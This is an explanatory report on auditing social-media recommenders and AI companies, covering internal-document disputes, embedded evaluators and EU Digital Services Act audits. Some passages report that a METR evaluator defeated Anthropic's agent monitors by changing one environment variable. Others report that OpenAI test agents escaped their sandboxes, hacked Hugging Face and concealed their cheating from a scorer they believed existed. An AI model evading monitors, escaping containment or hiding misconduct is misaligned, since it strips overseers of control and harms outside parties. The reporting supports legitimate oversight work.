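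A constraint that sounds organizational can turn out to be mostly financial. For example, one TikTok document conceded that more human moderators could label content to prevent filter bubbles, but objected that this "requires large human efforts". An auditor can estimate the cost of that work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200,000 videos a day become popular enough to need a label, and that each takes half a minute to label. That is about 1,670 hours of work a day, or about 240 moderators on seven-hour shifts. The auditor could then check the company's accounts to see whether it could afford them.

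The *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* cites CNN's reporting on a similar episode at Facebook. In August 2021 Zuckerberg turned down a request for more investment to address addiction, self-harm and bullying, on the grounds that staffing was "too constrained". Since Zuckerberg ran the company, an auditor would want to check which other teams grew that autumn. If none did, the constraint was probably real, but if several did, the refusal reflected a priority.

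Auditors can also test an operator's earlier statements against its later actions. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that when Meta settled with the US states in August 2026, it agreed to hide like counts from teenagers by default and to bar certain filters that imitate cosmetic procedures. In 2019, Zuckerberg had rejected a proposal to disable beauty filters, although senior executives, including the head of Instagram, supported it. Meta clearly considers both changes in the settlement technically possible. But a company may accept an expensive change to end a lawsuit, so the settlement does not show that the changes would have been cheap.

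Meta's remaining argument, made in an open letter to YouTube and TikTok on the day of the settlement, is that the protections would be truly effective only if all three companies adopted them. Meta is presumably worried that teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram will move to competing apps. The adults who left Facebook in the 2020 deactivation experiment moved only part of their Facebook time to other apps, but teenagers with a time limit may behave differently. Privileged access would help to check this, because Meta could introduce the limit for a random group of teenagers first and ask them, with their parents' consent, to share their phones' records of app use.

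### Testing a claimed trade-off

Suppose an operator claims that it cannot reduce exposure to harmful content without losing users, and its records contain an A/B test of five versions of the feed. The numbers in this example are invented. The test measures harmful exposure as the share of users who saw at least one self-harm video in a week, and retention as the share who still used the app a month later.

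| Version | Harmful exposure | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| A (live) | 2.0% | 80.0% |
| B | 1.5% | 79.9% |
| C | 1.7% | 80.3% |
| D | 2.4% | 80.9% |
| E | 1.1% | 77.5% |

Version C beats the live version, A, on both measures. For every million users, it would spare 3,000 people the exposure and keep 3,000 more on the app, so the claimed trade-off does not justify staying with A and its 2.0% exposure rate. Going beyond C does involve a trade-off. Moving from C to B would spare another 2,000 people per million but lose 4,000 users, and moving from B to E would spare 4,000 more but lose 24,000. The operator could fairly argue that getting down to E's rate of 1.1% would lose many users.

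Without C in the table, no version beats A on both measures, so the trade-off may be real. It may still be small, since B spares 5,000 people per million and loses only 1,000 users, which many people would consider worthwhile. The company may also never have looked for a version like C, so the auditor should check how many of the tested versions were designed to reduce harm.

Chance is another complication. By the rule of thumb used for the self-harm test, detecting C's gain of 0.3 points in retention takes

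16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.003² ≈ 284,000 users per group.

With 50,000 users per group, the test can reliably detect only retention changes of about 0.7 points or more, so C's true retention might still be lower than A's. When several versions are tested, the best result also tends to overstate that version's true performance, so the sensible next step is to test C against A again. Still, detecting the fall in exposure takes only about 35,000 users per group, so a test with 50,000 would give the operator good evidence that C reduces harm and no evidence that it drives people away.

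The operator might reply that C failed on something the table leaves out, such as revenue or computing costs. This is a legitimate answer if the launch review gave that reason at the time, but it deserves less trust if the reason first appears in the operator's reply to the auditor.

### How far to trust the documents

The dispute over Meta's Project Mercury shows how hard it is to judge a decision from extracts. School districts across the United States sued Meta and other platforms, and their lawyers obtained internal documents through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes a 2020 study from those documents, in which Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety,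 loneliness and social comparison. According to the filing, Meta then called off further work and internally blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. Carrier Management (2025) adds that a staff member privately insisted the findings were valid.

Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). The internal and public explanations may well be the same objection. People know when they have stopped using Facebook, and if they have read that it is bad for them, they may expect to feel better and say that they do. This is a real weakness of deactivation studies, but Meta's deactivation experiment with outside academics had it too, and the published results point the same way. Those results give the staff member's view some support. Their publication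 also makes it hard to argue that Meta suppressed all research of this kind.

The Mercury extracts reached the public through Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief meant to persuade a judge that the case deserved a trial. Lawyers naturally pick the documents that help their side, and they can also add to what a document says. Kentucky's complaint is a good example. TikTok had found that it takes 260 videos to form a habit. The investigators noted that videos can be as short as 8 seconds and concluded that an average user is likely to become addicted in under 35 minutes:

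260 × 8 seconds = 2,080 seconds ≈ 34.7 minutes

But 8 seconds is the shortest a video can be, not the average. At 20 seconds per video, watching the same number would take 87 minutes. The investigators also described forming a habit as becoming addicted, which is a considerably stronger claim.

Even an honest selection can mislead if the tests were short. The Mercury test lasted a week. Two of the advertising figures for Project Daisy cover 11 to 25 December, and advertising in the run-up to Christmas is not typical of the rest of the year. A loss that appears in the first two weeks may shrink as people get used to the change, or grow as they gradually leave.

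A document may also express only its author's opinion. The TikTok project manager who wrote that "our goal is not to reduce the time spent" might have been stating company policy, or just a personal understanding of one tool. Legal Newsline reports that documents released in Nebraska's suit attribute TikTok's success to "many coercive design tactics". An auditor would want to know whether that was written by senior managers or by a researcher trying to change their minds.

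A complete, dated record would resolve some of these doubts. In the Mercury case, the auditor could check whether anyone at Meta had written down the worry about people's expectations before the results came in. If the objection appears only afterwards, it looks like an excuse, particularly if the company had accepted the same method in studies with more flattering results. An auditor could also check who received a memo, who disagreed and what they decided. A dated log of changes would have spared Meta's academic partners much of the argument about the 63 emergency measures.

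The operator will know better than the auditor whether the record is complete. To check, the auditor could start from something the company can't easily leave out, such as the history of the live code, draw 50 changes from it at random, and ask for the proposal, test results and launch review for each. To find dropped versions, the auditor could draw another 50 from the list of tests in the experiment software. A few missing files would suggest ordinary sloppiness, but if most of the missing files concerned teenagers, the auditor should ask why.

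Development records would still leave gaps. They would not include results for tests that the company never ran, and staff who fear that their words will end up in court may write less down. Companies can also withhold privileged communications with their lawyers. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge in the states' case raised concerns about how Meta was handling this privilege. Legal constraints are therefore the hardest kind to verify, because the best evidence for them is legal advice that the operator can withhold.

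### How the lawsuits stood in 2026

After a hearing in January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to rule for Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat without a trial in a suit brought by the school district of Breathitt County, Kentucky. The ruling means a jury could reasonably side with the district, but it doesn't establish that the documents prove what the district's lawyers say. Meta settled with Breathitt in May, with about 1,200 other districts still suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit*.

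The states' case against Meta reached a jury in Oakland in August 2026. The privacy group EPIC notes that the states relied heavily on the company's internal research. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) traces the suit to 2021 newspaper reports about what Meta knew of Instagram's effects on teenagers. The two sides settled in the second week, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, and about $5 billion of the settlement depends on whether its rivals accept similar terms. The total could reach about $18 billion with a separate agreement in Texas, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

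TikTok also settled several cases before trial. In August it was finalizing agreements in three of them (Claims Journal, *TikTok Finalizing Trio of Settlements in Addiction Litigation*, 2026), and in September it agreed to pay Alabama $100 million (Moon, *TikTok will pay Alabama $100 million to settle social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026).

Because Meta settled, the Oakland jury never decided what the company's internal documents proved. The settlement provides for an independent auditor with access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data, internal documents and communications. An auditor would need roughly this access to test a claimed constraint, but this one has the narrower job of checking whether Meta makes the changes it agreed to. Bansal and Hendrix quote Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, who expects the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential.

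## Access to engineers and work on site

The auditor in Meta's settlement will be able to question the company's staff as well as read their documents. This could save a lot of time, because engineers know many things about a recommender that nobody has written down.

### What engineers can tell an auditor

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a video platform recommends more self-harm videos late at night, and asks for last year's ranking scores. According to the data catalogue, the platform deletes scores after 30 days. But an engineer on the ranking team may remember that somebody copied two months of them for a server test and never deleted the copy. The engineer could also explain that the night-time filter in the code has been off since spring, and that managers rejected a stricter filter because it also removed videos by suicide-prevention charities. The engineer might point out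 that most people let autoplay choose their videos at night and that autoplay uses a different model, so the auditor should ask for that model's scores.

This example is invented, but Bekavac and Mayer had a similar problem when they had to trace X's code by hand to find out which parts were live. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from an AI company. In March 2026, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the software that monitors the company's AI agents. METR found that changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read when they run, made the software misclassify an agent's traffic, so that the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's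 infrastructure. An evaluator testing a copy of the system elsewhere could easily have missed it, because it is hard to verify that a copy has the same settings.

Knott and colleagues noticed that companies mainly sent legal and policy teams, rather than engineers, to discussions about opening up recommenders. They want engineers to take part under non-disclosure agreements, because the questions are about mechanisms that engineers design and use. Lawyers would still check each study, but only after engineers and outside experts had drafted it. This seems sensible, since a lawyer can assess the few risks of a specific study more easily than all the risks they might imagine from "transparency" in general.

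Knott and colleagues don't think privacy-preserving software can replace conversations with engineers. Such software would let outsiders analyse data without seeing individual records, but new questions may need functions it doesn't yet have. The group therefore wants these conversations to start while the software is still in development and to continue afterwards.

### Independence by permission

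The most detailed account of outsiders working with a platform's staff comes from Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He was the official observer of the project in which Meta let academics experiment on its users around the 2020 US election. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), Wagner described his findings from watching more than 500 hours of meetings, conducting 41 interviews and reading the project's emails and drafts.

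The academics could check code and watch on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran analyses, but they never had the raw data on individual users. Academics who collaborate with social media companies often get such data by becoming temporary employees. This group ruled that out by deciding to take no money from Meta, so that nobody could say it had a financial stake in the results.

Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer the academics' questions truthfully and precisely, but were very unlikely to volunteer anything else they knew. In one episode that fits this description, the lead researchers on a paper wanted network data, which record who is connected to whom, but Meta would not provide them for individual users. After the journal *Science* accepted the paper, one academic said it would have been nice to have network data. A Meta researcher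 replied that they could have done that. When the academic objected that Meta had said no, the researcher explained that another paper in the same project was using different kinds of network data.

Wagner could not tell whether Meta's staff had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other, but the academics learned too late that there was another option. Wagner noticed possible holding back only over access to data. Meta's researchers eagerly offered suggestions about methods. An auditor should therefore be especially careful about accepting "no" to a request for data, and should ask what similar data the company has.

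Wagner concluded in *Science* that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the academics had "independence by permission". They controlled the design of the studies and the interpretation of the results, but only within limits that Meta set. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. It also did not let them invent new features to test. They could switch people to a chronological feed, for example, but could not design a new kind of feed that might reduce polarization.

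Meta's staff also influenced the order of the work, which shows that people who know the data well can steer an inquiry without saying anything false. They told Wagner that the experiments were probably the papers least likely to find large effects, and they recommended finishing these first. The academics agreed. There were innocent reasons for this order, since experiments are easier to analyse and top journals like them. But it meant that the first headlines were largely about how little Facebook's feed had changed people's attitudes, while a comprehensive paper on the information that circulates on Facebook had to wait.

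Meta described the arrangement differently. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". He pointed out that Meta did not pay them and had no authority to restrict their findings. Wagner agrees about the payments and found no sign that Meta had tampered with results, so the two disagree mostly about how independent the work was before there were results. If a company decides which data to share and which changes to test, "full operational" independence is an overstatement.

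The academics largely kept Meta's publicity department out of their work. They hired their own public relations firm, and Meta employees outside the research team were not supposed to see the first four papers until a few weeks before publication. When Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, the academics' leaders objected, and the company waited. According to both Wagner and *Science*, the statement went further than the findings. But few researchers could copy this arrangement, because most universities cannot pay for assistants and a public relations firm on a project like this.

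### Six days at OpenAI

A much shorter inquiry took place in the summer of 2026 at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another research organization, investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

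OpenAI had planned for the investigators to stay two days. In their first report, they raised questions about how the company had put together the data, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days to clear these up. They noted gaps in the data in their second report, so they returned for another two days and got a fuller set of transcripts. Until this last visit, they had thought that "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the agents' messages, meant a phase of some project. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to one that had organized much of the others' work. If the inquiry had ended after two days, the investigators might have seriously misreported who was in charge.

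Investigators can also draw false conclusions from logs if they have nobody to ask. The agents went to great trouble to hide their cheating because they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts. METR believes OpenAI never built this scorer. Someone who had only the transcripts would have found many agents discussing it as if it were real, and could easily have reported that it existed.

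But six days is very little time. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. If the three of them had shared out the reading and done nothing else for eight hours a day, they would have had less than seven minutes for each transcript:

3 people × 6 days × 8 hours × 60 minutes / 1,300 ≈ 6.6 minutes

They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

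*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) calls this the only external investigation of the breach and lists its other limits. The investigators could answer only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information. The scope also excluded how OpenAI had run its own investigation and what it planned to fix.

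Accounts differ on the period the investigation covered. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts its team reviewed were from 7 July or later. The wider scope therefore made little difference in practice, which is a good reason for auditors to publish what data they received as well as what they had permission to study.

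METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* complained that OpenAI had demanded "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The criticism of the terms is fair, though OpenAI did invite the investigators back twice and gave them more data when they asked.

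### Embedded evaluators at AI companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to that of an employee. This arrangement is probably the closest current model for auditing a recommender on site. Some recommender operators have also let outsiders examine their AI models. Google, which owns YouTube, and Meta gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

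On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require certain redactions.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. All four publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The table compares METR's terms with those described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

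| Evaluator and company | Length of stay | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Three people, six days | Transcripts and answers from staff, for seven agreed questions | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people, ongoing | Close to an employee's | METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether they matter to its findings |
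| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people, four months | Training, evaluations and internal use of models, within set rules | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on each request for further access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promising "employee level" access and reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this. *OpenAI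 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that the programme breaks Altman's promise, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to let them in.

The first results from Anthropic came out on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

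Readers still can't check METR's reasoning. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Because the evidence was ambiguous, readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty in reporting, so it matters a lot whether working closely with Anthropic has affected that judgement.

### Does closeness soften an auditor's judgement?

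In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR says that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that its team worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. It says these concerns affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its main claims and conclusions. An auditor who worries about losing future access has a reason to tone down a report, even if everything in it is true.

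*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No." Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw by that standard.

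Seven weeks after Gyges wrote this, METR publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic, about the dangers of AI that automates AI research, which the company had assessed in its August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Embedded evaluators can therefore contradict a company in print, though this disagreement was fairly mild because METR shared Anthropic's view of the actual danger. A finding that forced a company to delay a product would be a harder test.

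Keeping a distance also has drawbacks, and how serious they are depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues ran simulated audits in which they varied how much of a model's inner workings the auditor could see, the number of queries allowed and the computing power available. More queries and computing power helped more than seeing the inner workings when the task was to measure how differently small classifiers treated two groups of people, but seeing the inner workings was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in false answers.

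These were not recommenders, but the result probably carries over in part. With enough donated data, an outside auditor can count how many political videos people see on TikTok without access to its staff, but is at a much greater disadvantage when checking whether the operator's account of the system is true. Goyal and colleagues describe arrangements ranging from a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access to many third-party auditors with less access and more independence. Using both would make sense, since the third-party auditors could check at least some of what the embedded evaluators report.

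When an audit asks why a recommender behaves as it does, keeping auditors away from the engineers probably does more harm than letting them work closely together. An auditor who never talks to the engineers is almost certain to misunderstand something, as the investigators at OpenAI nearly did, while there are known ways to reduce the effects of familiarity. Banks and their regulators have long dealt with the same problem. In the US, certain senior bank examiners may not take paid work from a bank for one year after supervising it. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Charnock and colleagues mainly discuss such periods as a way to stop evaluators from carrying secrets to competitors, but a ban on jobs at the audited company would also remove one motive for going easy on it.

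### Getting fuller answers

The network data episode suggests that auditors should put important questions in writing and ask for written answers. If the company turns down a request, it should have to say whether it refuses to share the data, doesn't have them, or has something similar. Auditors could end every list of questions with a general one, such as "Which other data, tests or colleagues could help us answer this?" An employee can answer a narrow question truthfully without mentioning other datasets, but leaving a known dataset out of the answer to the general question would mean misleading the auditor.

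Written answers alone wouldn't be enough, because company lawyers would probably edit them. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may say more in informal conversations with on-site reviewers than through official channels, and may mention worries they haven't raised with their managers. An auditor could use these conversations to learn what to ask, then request the answers in writing. The auditor would need to protect the source, which may be difficult if only three people at the company know about a problem.

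Wagner therefore wants legal protection for researchers inside platforms who share data or speak openly about how the company works. A duty to disclose would work better with such protection, because an engineer who could be fired for helping will interpret the duty as narrowly as possible. Putting the duty on the company would also be fairer, because management would then be responsible for incomplete answers.

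The auditor should also be able to choose whom to interview. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies give evaluators any information they request unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and that companies tell them the reason. The same rule could apply to requests for interviews. An auditor who has drawn 50 code changes at random could ask to speak to the engineer who made each one, instead of meeting only the spokespeople that management selects. If the company refused many of these interviews, the auditor could publish the number, much as Transluce plans to do with refused requests for access. Some interviews should take place without a manager present.

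Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organizing the work around specific safety claims that the developer makes and the evaluator tries to verify or refute. A recommender's operator might claim, for example, that its filter catches 95% of self-harm videos before they reach teenagers. The auditor would then know which engineers to see first, and the operator could not easily change the claim afterwards. But a company will choose claims it expects the auditor to verify, so the auditor also needs time for other questions.

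Someone other than the auditor should see the redacted material. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access or redactions to the same committee. This is better than letting the managers under review decide, although the committee still belongs to the organization that controls OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the most serious unresolved concerns eventually go to a government body.

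None of these safeguards helps if the company can end the audit whenever it likes. Gyges objects that METR's authority at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to, and Charnock and colleagues mention contracts that could let a developer withdraw before an evaluator publishes its findings. An auditor under such a contract could lose access for asking a question that would expose a problem, unless a law requires the company to answer.

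## Access required by law and what it has delivered

The European Union has had such a law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), since 2022. It puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use every month. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides which services these are and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list in August 2026. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando challenged their listing in court, lost, and have appealed.

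### Who can demand what

Under Article 37 of the DSA, each company on the list must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. It has to give the auditors all relevant data, let them into its premises and answer their questions. The auditors check whether the company meets its duties under the DSA and give a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the verdict is not "positive", they recommend changes, and the company has a month to set out how it will make them or justify doing something else.

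Regulators can go further. Under Article 40, the Commission can demand any data it needs to check compliance, and can make a company explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender. The national regulator where the company has its EU base can do the same, and for most of the largest platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The Commission can also send officials to enter offices, copy records and question staff under Article 69. Under Article 72, it can order access to databases and algorithms, and appoint outside experts to help. Such an expert probably has the strongest legal claim to inside access of any outsider in the EU.

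Researchers can request non-public data under Article 40(4) if a national regulator has vetted them. They must use the data to study "systemic risks", which include illegal content and harm to elections, minors or mental health.

| Who | Code and algorithms | Data | Premises | Explanations and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid auditors (Article 37) | Not named, but the audit rules include tests of algorithms | All relevant data | Yes | Answers to spoken and written questions |
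| European Commission (Articles 40, 69 and 72) | Yes | Yes | Yes, during an inspection | Yes, including questions to staff during an inspection |
| National regulator (Article 40) | Explanations only | Data needed to check compliance | Not under this article | Explanations of design, logic, functioning and testing |
| Vetted researchers (Article 40(4)) | Not named | Non-public data needed for the approved study | No | No |

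The Commission has added two delegated regulations, which set detailed rules. One covers how auditors plan, test and report. Solarova and colleagues point out that its standard of evidence is loose. It requires evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable but sets no thresholds, so auditors have a lot of discretion.

The other regulation covers researchers' access to data. Annabell's *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026) notes that neither this regulation nor the DSA defines "data", and argues that companies use the gap to narrow the word to predefined sets of aggregated, anonymised numbers. A researcher who wants to know why a company dropped a safer version of its feed might find the answer in the minutes of the launch meeting, but the company could argue that minutes are not data.

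### How the first auditors tested recommenders

The first audits covered August 2023 to June 2024. Solarova and colleagues analysed four of the reports, written by the accounting firms Ernst & Young (EY), on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG, on TikTok. Both firms followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking claims other than financial statements. Its methods come from financial auditing. Auditors inspect records, watch a procedure, question staff, seek confirmation from third parties or repeat a procedure themselves.

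These methods suit controls such as a rule that two managers must approve every large payment. If the rule works in March, it will probably work in April. A recommender keeps retraining on new data while engineers change it, so passing a test in March is much weaker evidence that it would pass in April.

The DSA requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. If a platform offers several versions of its recommender, users must be able to switch between them easily. The largest platforms must also offer a version that does not use profiling, which means inferring things about the user from personal data. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares how auditors tested these duties in the first round.

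| Platform | What the auditor did |
|---|---|
| Facebook | Questioned management, checked that the options were easy to reach, and looked at documentation and "a sample change" to a recommender |
| YouTube | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options, and inspected code |
| Pinterest | Inspected code and documentation to check that opting out of profiling affected the recommender |
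| Snapchat | Inspected the live code behind the users' setting, and checked whether the company had tested and approved a sample of its recommenders |
| TikTok | Checked the design of the options and whether they altered the recommendations |
| X | Cut back its planned tests because the necessary experts were not available |

Some auditors saw code. X's auditor did not have the right people to ask. YouTube's auditors ran the most convincing test, because they checked whether the setting changed what users saw. But they did not publish the size of the effect, and a setting that replaced one video in a hundred might have passed.

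If "a sample change" means one change, Facebook's auditors could easily have missed a problem. Suppose a company skipped its own review for one change in ten. An auditor who checked a single change would miss this nine times out of ten. The auditor would need to check 29 changes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one skipped review, since 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047.

EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical. Solarova and colleagues suspect that EY's method was too coarse to detect differences between two platforms with different users. EY could reply that Meta runs both under the same internal controls, so the same tests should give the same results. That would be reasonable if the audit covered only Meta's controls, but it wouldn't show whether the settings work equally well in both apps.

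Auditors also relied on the companies' own definitions. EY noted that "many of the obligations" required Meta to make its own legal determinations, set benchmarks or define ambiguous terms. For example, the DSA bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. The audit interpreted this as referring to the user's stated age, so a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 would count as an adult. TikTok defined the "main parameters" of its recommender as "broad categories of signals", and its definition of "easily accessible" is blacked out in the public report.

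Companies' explanations of their own systems aren't always correct either. Solarova and colleagues cite research on the labels TikTok uses to explain why it recommended a video. The label "You commented on similar videos" appeared on 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything.

### Why candour led to worse verdicts

KPMG found that TikTok's options changed the recommendations when it checked. But it said it could not determine whether the options had worked throughout the audit period, because it could not get "sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the recommender. TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted such limits. YouTube and Meta received positive ones, although Solarova and colleagues think their auditors faced comparable difficulties. For instance, EY said it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube sorts minors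 from adults, but published no accuracy figure.

The verdicts probably differ because the firms set themselves different tests. An auditor can confirm that a button exists by visiting the site once, but needs a record of every relevant change to confirm that it worked all year. Without that record, the auditor can't honestly give a positive verdict. The verdicts therefore don't show that TikTok's options worked any worse than Facebook's.

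This gives companies a reason to prefer auditors who ask easier questions. It could also encourage TikTok to keep a complete log of changes, which could get it a better verdict next time and would help every later auditor.

KPMG declined to assess TikTok's general duty to protect minors because the Commission already had proceedings open. Perhaps the auditor did not want to prejudge them, but readers of the audit learned nothing about one of the risks that worried the regulator most.

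Solarova and colleagues want auditors to add sock-puppet tests. This seems worth doing, especially since DSA auditors could check the bots' results against the platform's logs of real users. EY and KPMG may have done more technical work than their public reports describe, because those reports leave out confidential annexes. These were also the first audits under the DSA, which leaves many of its terms undefined.

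### Paying one's own auditor

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace it. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, report that X switched firms after a critical first audit. They call that audit the only critical one of the first round, which seems too strong given KPMG's negative conclusions on TikTok. Critics of such arrangements speak of "audit-washing", in which a company uses a shallow audit to look accountable.

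The DSA bars auditors from accepting a fee that depends on the result, and from selling the company other services related to the audited matters in the year before or the year after the audit. It also bars a firm from auditing the same company for more than ten years in a row. But ten years of fees are still a lot to lose, and nothing in Article 37 prevents a company from dropping an auditor because of a bad report.

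There is a case for letting companies pay for their audits. Taxpayers would otherwise have to fund the work, and large audit firms have the staff and professional standards to do it every year. Some auditors have also reached conclusions unfavorable to their clients. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes one example. The pornography site Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

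This shows that a paid auditor can give a company two negative verdicts and keep it as a client. It is weaker evidence about recommender audits, because anyone can open Pornhub and see whether it checks visitors' ages. A negative verdict on something that only the auditor and the company could see would be a harder test of independence. The closest example is KPMG's negative verdict on TikTok's unrecorded changes.

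When Scott and Jahangir wrote on 1 December, some of the 2026 reports were not yet out. The ones they read focus heavily on child safety, and most companies now compare their practices with the guidelines on minors that the Commission published in July 2025. Meta says it has "fully integrated" them. This shared benchmark should make the reports easier to compare than the first ones, in which each company could supply its own definitions. But Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports still don't address whether the companies are keeping users safe.

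Solarova and colleagues mention rotating firms, publicly funded auditors and adversarial audits as neglected alternatives. A smaller change, having the regulator assign the auditor while the company still pays, might achieve much of the same because the auditor would have less reason to please the company.

### What the Commission found with its own access

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that TikTok had probably broken the DSA by leading users into "rabbit holes" of videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. The Wall Street Journal's bots had found much the same problem five years earlier. The finding is preliminary, and TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply before any final decision.

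*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm came from repetition. They concluded that TikTok's measures to vary the feed were ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments but, in the Commission's view, had not analysed them properly.

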